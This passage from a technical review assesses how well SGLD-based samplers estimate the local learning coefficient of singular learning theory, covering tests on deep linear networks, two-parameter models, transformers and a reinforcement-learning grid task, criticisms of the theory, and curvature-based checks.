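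The two adaptive samplers did best on large networks at special points. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but these two were accurate over a wider range and their estimates varied less. At the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate on average, a substantial share of its runs diverged, probably because it uses one step size for every weight, which has to be small enough for the steepest direction. RMSPropSGLD takes smaller steps for weights with large gradients and larger steps for the others. The adaptive samplers also ranked networks by LLC more reliably, which matters because researchers often care more about whether the LLC rises or falls during training than about its absolute value.

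Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD to AdamSGLD because its failures are easier to notice. When the step size is too large, RMSPropSGLD's estimates jump to far above d/2, the largest possible value, while AdamSGLD's get worse gradually, with no clear warning.

The ranking changes on small networks. There, SGHMC and SGNHT performed best over the two kinds of point together, and the other samplers had opposite biases:

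- Plain SGLD was accurate at generic points but gave estimates that were too low at special points.
- RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD gave estimates that were too high at generic points, with little or no such bias at special points.

Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the adaptive samplers' bias. Whether it underestimates the lower LLC or overestimates the higher one, the bias would exaggerate the contrast between a more degenerate solution and a less degenerate one. The comparisons also used the step size that gave each sampler its best average accuracy, which nobody can identify when the true LLC is unknown. No one can yet compute exact values at generic points in large networks, so it is an open question whether the adaptive samplers are also biased there.

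### Two-parameter models and noisy losses

DLNs are one family of models, with one kind of loss. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) provides a much more general source of exact values, but only for models with two parameters. Its algorithm finds the learning coefficient at a given point whenever one can replace K by a polynomial with rational coefficients.

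The method plots each term aⁱbʲ of the polynomial as the point (i, j), attaches to each point the quadrant above and to the right of it, and takes the convex hull of these quadrants. If the diagonal enters this region at (c, c), then λ = 1/c, provided that the coordinates are suitable. For a² + b², the diagonal enters at (1, 1), so λ = 1. For a²b², it enters at (2, 2), so λ = 1/2. The original coordinates are unsuitable for (b − a)², where they give c = 1. Substituting b + a for b turns the polynomial into b², which gives c = 2 and the correct λ of 1/2. For some polynomials, earlier methods would never stop making such substitutions. Sergeant-Perthuis and his co-authors prove an upper bound on the number needed.

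They applied the algorithm to small networks that use the same two parameters in every layer and raise each unit's input to a fixed power. When the power is 2, λ falls from 3/4 for one layer to 3/124 for five. They then estimated λ for the same networks by running SGLD with Timaeus's software. Every estimate was too low, by 9.7% for one layer and by 75.2% for five, and SGLD produced no estimate for some of the larger networks.

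This result may differ from the good results on DLNs because Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used a single group of settings throughout, and they note that the estimator is sensitive to them. The deepest networks would also be hard for any sampler. When λ = 3/124, making the permitted loss a million times smaller shrinks the volume of the low-loss region by only 28%, so at a realistic n that region may be nearly as wide as the one to which the pull confines the weights. The experiment is a good reason not to reuse one model's settings on another, but it is weaker evidence about what careful tuning could achieve.

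Cai studies a different source of error, the noise from measuring the loss on minibatches. Cai starts with a variant of the estimator that Toru Imai proposed in 2019, λ̂ = (nβ)² Var(Lₙ). It uses the variance of the loss and doesn't need the loss at w*, which is convenient during training, before the weights reach a minimum. But minibatch noise adds to the variance, and the factor (nβ)² magnifies it. Cai's correction measures the loss several times at the same weights, on fresh minibatches, and subtracts the variance due to noise. In toy tests on u² and u²v², both with λ = 1/2, the correction reduced the estimate from 6.8 to 0.58 for u² and from 6.7 to 0.43 for u²v².

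Those two numbers are close to what the method should return with finite n and finite steps. For u², Cai calculates that the step size alone raises the target from 0.5 to 0.554. The correction removes noise from the measured losses but not from the gradients that update the weights. These toy tests used exact gradients.

### What Hayashi's values could add

Hayashi suggested early on, in *The Exact Asymptotic Form of Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, that exact values might make it possible to evaluate how precisely a sampler approximates the posterior. The tests on neural networks developed separately. Lau and colleagues take their values from Aoyagi, and neither they nor Hitchcock and Hoogland cite Hayashi. None of the five studies discussed in this section uses LDA or non-negative MF. Hayashi proposed the idea and solved a closely related model, but he therefore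 did not supply the benchmarks.

Hayashi's formula would allow tests at a useful scale. With 10,000 words, 1,000 documents and 100 topics, LDA has about 1.1 million parameters. If the true model has 50 topics, λ is 297,000 and d/2 is 549,450. Like Aoyagi's values, this λ is global, so choosing w* carelessly would repeat the flaw in the first DLN tests. One could avoid this by splitting each true topic into two identical copies and dividing its share between them in the same proportion in every document. The factors U and V from his proof then both have the lowest possible rank, and the LLC equals the global λ.

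A test on LDA would differ from the DLN tests because LDA's parameters are constrained probabilities, while an SGLD step can go in any direction. The tester would have to keep the weights within bounds or rewrite the probabilities in terms of unrestricted numbers. Lau and colleagues show that a smooth, invertible change of variables leaves the LLC unchanged, so rewriting the probabilities is safe as long as none of them is zero at w*.

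The data and the loss would also differ. A DLN predicts continuous numbers, and its loss is the squared error, which is a polynomial in the weights. LDA predicts words, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the word that occurred. The gradient of this loss can become extremely large when that probability is close to zero. Language models train on discrete data with the same kind of loss, so testing a sampler on LDA would help show how it handles this difficulty, which DLNs lack.

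LDA would not, however, supply a new kind of singularity, because its loss reduces to MF plus some ordinary quadratic directions. Non-negative MF would test whether a sampler works at the boundary of the permitted region, which DLNs can't do because they have no such boundary. Hayashi and Watanabe's bound is exact when the true matrix is zero, and every optimal parameter then lies on the boundary.

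## Do results on solved models carry over to deep networks?

The tests on DLNs show that an estimator can get the scale of the LLC right in models where the exact value is known. Researchers want to use it on image classifiers and language models, for which no exact value is available. How well the tests support that use depends on what these networks have in common with products of matrices and whether the theory's assumptions still hold for them.

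### Degeneracy that linear networks lack

In a DLN, the LLC is half the number of independent conditions that the weights must meet to be optimal. In the two-matrix example, λ = 42 comes from 84 conditions. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that in other models this rule gives only an upper bound, so DLNs don't cover the full range of degeneracy.

The DLN rule can fail for a single nonlinear unit. Take a squared-ReLU unit, which squares positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones, with incoming weight a and outgoing weight c. If the true output is zero, K behaves like c²a⁴. Then λ is 1/4, because K rises only with the fourth power of a. The DLN rule would give 1/2, because the weights are optimal when a = 0 or c = 0, which counts as one condition.

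Some parts of a nonlinear network resemble a DLN, such as ReLU units that are active on every input and so behave linearly. But nobody has an exact λ for a realistic network that mixes these parts with others, so estimates for such a network can't be checked against a known value.

The usual reply is that comparisons matter more than absolute values. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on a standard set of small photographs, and varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum consistently gave lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. The training loss was zero in most runs, so it could not distinguish the networks. However, flatter minima could produce the same trend without a lower λ, because the estimator resembles older measures of flatness, which average the rise in loss over random changes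 to the weights.

Hitchcock and Hoogland tried two of their samplers on a small language model, a four-layer transformer. They estimated the LLC of individual attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, and show the results for one head. RMSPropSGLD gave similar curves over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD, and it failed visibly when the step size was too large. This matches its behaviour in DLNs. Because the head's true LLC is unknown, they could compare only the samplers' stability. Stable estimates can still be wrong, as RMSPropSGLD's were at generic points in small DLNs.

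The most informative result on transformers comes from Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They computed a "refined" LLC for each head in a two-layer transformer by letting the sampler change only that head's weights. When they grouped the heads by the shape of their LLC curves over training, the groups matched the heads' functions, as identified by other methods. In the second layer, heads with low values tended to follow short rules, such as matching brackets or continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier. Heads with high values had memorized many common phrases.

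Wang and colleagues also used the measure to predict a difference between two heads that continue repeated sequences. The heads had nearly equal LLCs on ordinary text, but one had a higher LLC on computer code, which suggested that it had specialized in patterns common in code. When they disabled each head in turn, the predictions that worsened most without the head with the higher LLC on code did involve more punctuation and special characters. This is good evidence that the estimates contain information about what a component does. It doesn't show that they equal λ, and Wang and colleagues expect them only to rank the heads correctly.

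Even the ranking of networks can be wrong if the estimation errors differ between them. To keep the ResNet18 estimates comparable, Lau and colleagues used the same sampler settings throughout each comparison, and they removed the few negative or divergent results by hand. In *Measuring Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) found no single group of settings that worked for all 18 checkpoints of small transformers trained on arithmetic. Even after separate tuning, seven gave negative or unconverged estimates and were left out of the comparison. Four of those seven had been trained with the same optimizer without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Shared settings therefore make estimates more comparable but can make them less accurate, and discarding failed estimates can remove one kind of network more often than another.

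### Assumptions that fail in practice

The simplest case of the theory, like Hayashi's theorem, assumes that some parameter reproduces the true distribution. Watanabe's weaker condition, relatively finite variance, requires that all optimal parameters give the same distribution, and that the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio between an optimal parameter and another one be at most a constant times its mean. This means the random error in comparing the two parameters has to shrink as their difference in loss shrinks. A deep linear network that learns from the outputs of another deep linear network automatically meets both requirements. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data.

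Suppose a coin is fair, but the model requires the probability of heads to be at most 0.4 or at least 0.6. The values 0.4 and 0.6 fit equally well on average but give different distributions. After 10,000 tosses, the difference between their log-likelihoods has a standard deviation of about 40, while the complexity term λ log n is only 9.2, since λ = 1 at each value. Which value the posterior concentrates near is therefore mostly due to chance. In neural networks, this is a bigger risk when comparing two distant solutions than when measuring the LLC of either one, because the LLC needs the condition to hold only in a small neighbourhood.

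The theory of the LLC also requires w* to be a local minimum that is at least as degenerate as any nearby point with the same loss. Researchers often estimate the LLC during training, when the weights are unlikely to be at a minimum, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

Then there is the limit of infinite n. For a direction in which the loss is quadratic with curvature h, a perfect sampler returns

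½ · nβh/(nβh + γ),

where β and γ are the estimator's temperature and pull. This approaches the correct value of 1/2 only when nβh is much larger than γ. A direction with very small curvature contributes almost nothing, just as if it were completely flat.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) fits polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 to 500 data points. Such a model is regular, so λ should be half the number of coefficients, but the estimates were lower, especially when the inputs came from a narrow interval. This is probably because high powers of small numbers are tiny. If the inputs are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the coefficient of x¹⁰, taken alone, contributes a few millionths to the estimate instead of 1/2, and raising its contribution to even 1/4 would take hundreds of millions of examples.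 The paper instead suggests that a narrow interval makes the model singular, but that can't be right, because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval. Real networks may also have many parameter directions with very small effects, and an estimate at one sample size can't distinguish these from truly degenerate directions.

### No guarantee for the sampler

The known theorems about SGLD don't make up for the lack of exact values, because they don't cover even the DLNs on which SGLD passed its tests. The guarantees that it samples from the right distribution generally require the loss gradient to grow no faster than the distance from the origin, or impose a similar limit. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a DLN with N weight matrices is a polynomial of degree 2N. Its gradient therefore has degree 2N − 1, which meets the requirement only when N = 1, the one case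 without degeneracy.

The cross, K = (ab)², shows how the sampler can fail. When a = b = s, one gradient step changes s to about s(1 − δnβs²), where δ is the step size. If δnβs² exceeds 2, the step overshoots the minimum and lands further away, so the next step overshoots by more. With a million data points and the step size that Lau and colleagues used for DLNs of about a million parameters, this happens once s passes 23.5. Random noise would eventually carry the chain that far, but practically never in a run of 50,000 steps that starts at zero.

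The missing guarantee therefore matters less for short local runs than it may seem, but we still don't know which region such a run explores. The Gaussian pull sets no boundary, and a chain may stop long before exploring the area the pull allows. In the ResNet18 runs, 3,000 steps of noise would move a weight unconstrained by the loss by about 0.024, while the pull alone would let it spread to about 1. The largest DLN runs covered a similar distance, 0.03, and still gave estimates of the right size. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider understanding what determines this region central to explaining why the samplers work.

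### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Even a perfect estimate of λ describes a Bayesian posterior, not the outcome of gradient descent. Lau and colleagues suspect the LLC plays a similar role in both, but nobody has proved it. In 2023, Zhongtian Chen and colleagues proposed the more specific hypothesis that when training jumps from one plateau to another, the posterior makes a corresponding jump at some sample size.

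The ResNet18 results show that the correspondence can't be complete. The posterior depends on the model, the data and the prior, but not on the learning rate, batch size or momentum. Changing any of these three settings nevertheless changed the estimated LLC of the trained network. The optimizer evidently influences which solution training finds, even if it also favors degenerate ones, as the posterior does.

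*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the best possible expected reward and the agent's own. The paper defines a generalized posterior that gives more weight to policies with low estimated regret, and proves that the LLC of the regret governs where this posterior concentrates. The theorem assumes that no episode can earn more than the best policy's expected reward from the same starting point. This holds, for example, when actions have no random effects and the network can represent an optimal policy. At a local minimum that isn't optimal overall, one must also verify a variance condition.

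They tested the idea on a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on an 11×11 grid. In 40% of training episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Training typically went through three phases:

| Behaviour | Mean LLC estimate (25 networks) |
|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| Heads for the corner, and takes the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
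| Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

Regret fell sharply at each transition while the LLC estimate rose, as Elliott and colleagues had predicted. But many accounts of learning would predict that a more capable policy is more complex. The last phase was more distinctive, because the estimate slowly declined while the behaviour hardly changed. One would expect this decline if gradient descent also drifts toward more degenerate weights.

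The proof still concerns only the generalized posterior. Gradient descent on the estimated regret amounts to a standard training rule for agents, so agents trained this way share an objective with the posterior. Elliott and colleagues call the exact relationship between the two an open challenge. The theory predicts after how many episodes the posterior should switch policies, but nobody has worked out how many training steps that corresponds to. Lakkapragada tried to relate the timing of transitions to changes in free energy. The relation was loose in 168 networks that learned modular addition, and in a second toy model its direction depended on the method for detecting transitions.

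### Simple for which model?

Joar Skalse raised a different problem in a 2023 post, *My criticism of singular learning theory*. Neural networks seem biased toward simple functions, and Skalse pointed out that explaining this by a bias toward low λ is circular, as Lau and colleagues acknowledge. A low λ means that a function is easy for this particular model to represent, so the explanation only restates the model's bias. The theory would still have to explain why those functions are simple in any other sense.

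Lau and colleagues concede this and give an example of their own. Let f₁ be a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ a complicated one, such as a random lookup table. The model has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and computes

w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂.

If the truth is f₂, the lookup table, the optimal parameter is w = 0. The error near it is proportional to w⁸, so K behaves like w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. If the truth is f₁, the identity, the optimal parameter is w = 1. Near it, 1 − w⁸ is about 8(1 − w), so K is quadratic in 1 − w and λ = 1/2. Ignoring constant factors, K is below 0.0001 for 56% of the values of w when the truth is the lookup table, compared with 0.13% when it is the identity, so this model is strongly biased toward the complicated function.

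They reply that the example is contrived because its parameter blends two functions chosen in advance, whereas the weights of a real network act more like a program's source code. They think that, for neural networks, the LLC might track a kind of complexity that doesn't depend on the model. This is a conjecture, and Skalse's logical point still holds.

DLNs offer some support for the conjecture. In the 10–10–10 network, λ is 37.5 when the true matrix has rank 0, 42 for rank 2 and 50 for rank 10, so lower-rank matrices, which are simpler in the ordinary sense, have a lower λ. The attention heads that Wang and colleagues studied also fit the conjecture. However, Lakkapragada mentions, without giving data, that on a sine-wave task a wide ReLU network that memorized had a lower LLC than a generalizing linear model built from sine waves. Differences in LLC between architectures are therefore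 a poor guide to which solution is simpler. Comparisons within one architecture avoid that problem but still rely on the conjecture.

### Checks without sampling

Curvature provides a partial check on any estimate. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its rank R is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves. Near a minimum, one can choose coordinates in which K is a sum of R squares plus a function of the other d − R coordinates. The squares contribute R/2 to λ. The remaining function starts at the fourth order or higher, so it contributes between 0 and (d − R)/4. Therefore

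R/2 ≤ λ ≤ (d + R)/4.

For the two-matrix network with 200 parameters, R is 36 at the special points, so λ must lie between 18 and 59. Its exact value is 42. Where one matrix is invertible, R is 100 and λ must lie between 50 and 75. Its exact value there is 50. The bounds can rule out a badly wrong estimate, but they are too wide to confirm a good one. In a large trained network, zero curvature is also hard to distinguish from very small curvature.

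The Hessian's rank also doesn't measure how flat a degenerate direction is. Both u⁴ and u⁶ have a Hessian of rank 0 at the minimum, but λ is 1/4 for the first and 1/6 for the second. Shirodkar estimates the power at which the loss rises by moving the weights along a chosen direction and recording how fast the Fisher information grows. For a dead squared-ReLU unit, the method correctly finds that the loss rises with the sixth power when both of its weights grow together, which gives 1/6 for that direction. The unit's LLC can differ from this value, as in the earlier example, c²a⁴, where it is 1/4, so finding the LLC still requires working out how the directions combine.

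Shirodkar also ran SGLD on a transformer with squared-ReLU units. After calibration, the LLC estimate was 116.7 ± 2.2 for the whole network and 147 ± 2 for one block. The estimate for a single dead unit was negative at every setting, but a true LLC cannot be negative. On a second network with a different activation function, settings fixed in advance gave an estimate of 157 ± 57, and the chains had not converged.

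In a singular model, a block can have a higher LLC than the network that contains it, because the other weights may be able to compensate for changes in the block. This could not happen with a quadratic loss and the same settings. For example, K = (a² + b² + c² − e)² has λ = 1/2 at the origin, but holding e fixed at 0 raises λ to 3/4. The two estimates may therefore both be right. The small error bars can't show whether they are, because they don't include errors that all the chains share.

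In another group of transformers, trained with seven optimizers, Shirodkar compared SGLD estimates for individual blocks with an effective dimension calculated from approximate curvature alone. The rank correlation was 0.82 for the feed-forward blocks and 0.79 for the attention blocks, so a curvature calculation that takes little compute recovers much of the ordering that SGLD provides. This supports using the estimates for comparisons, but it also suggests that in these networks they largely reflect ordinary curvature, and to a lesser extent the higher-order degeneracy that distinguishes λ from older measures.
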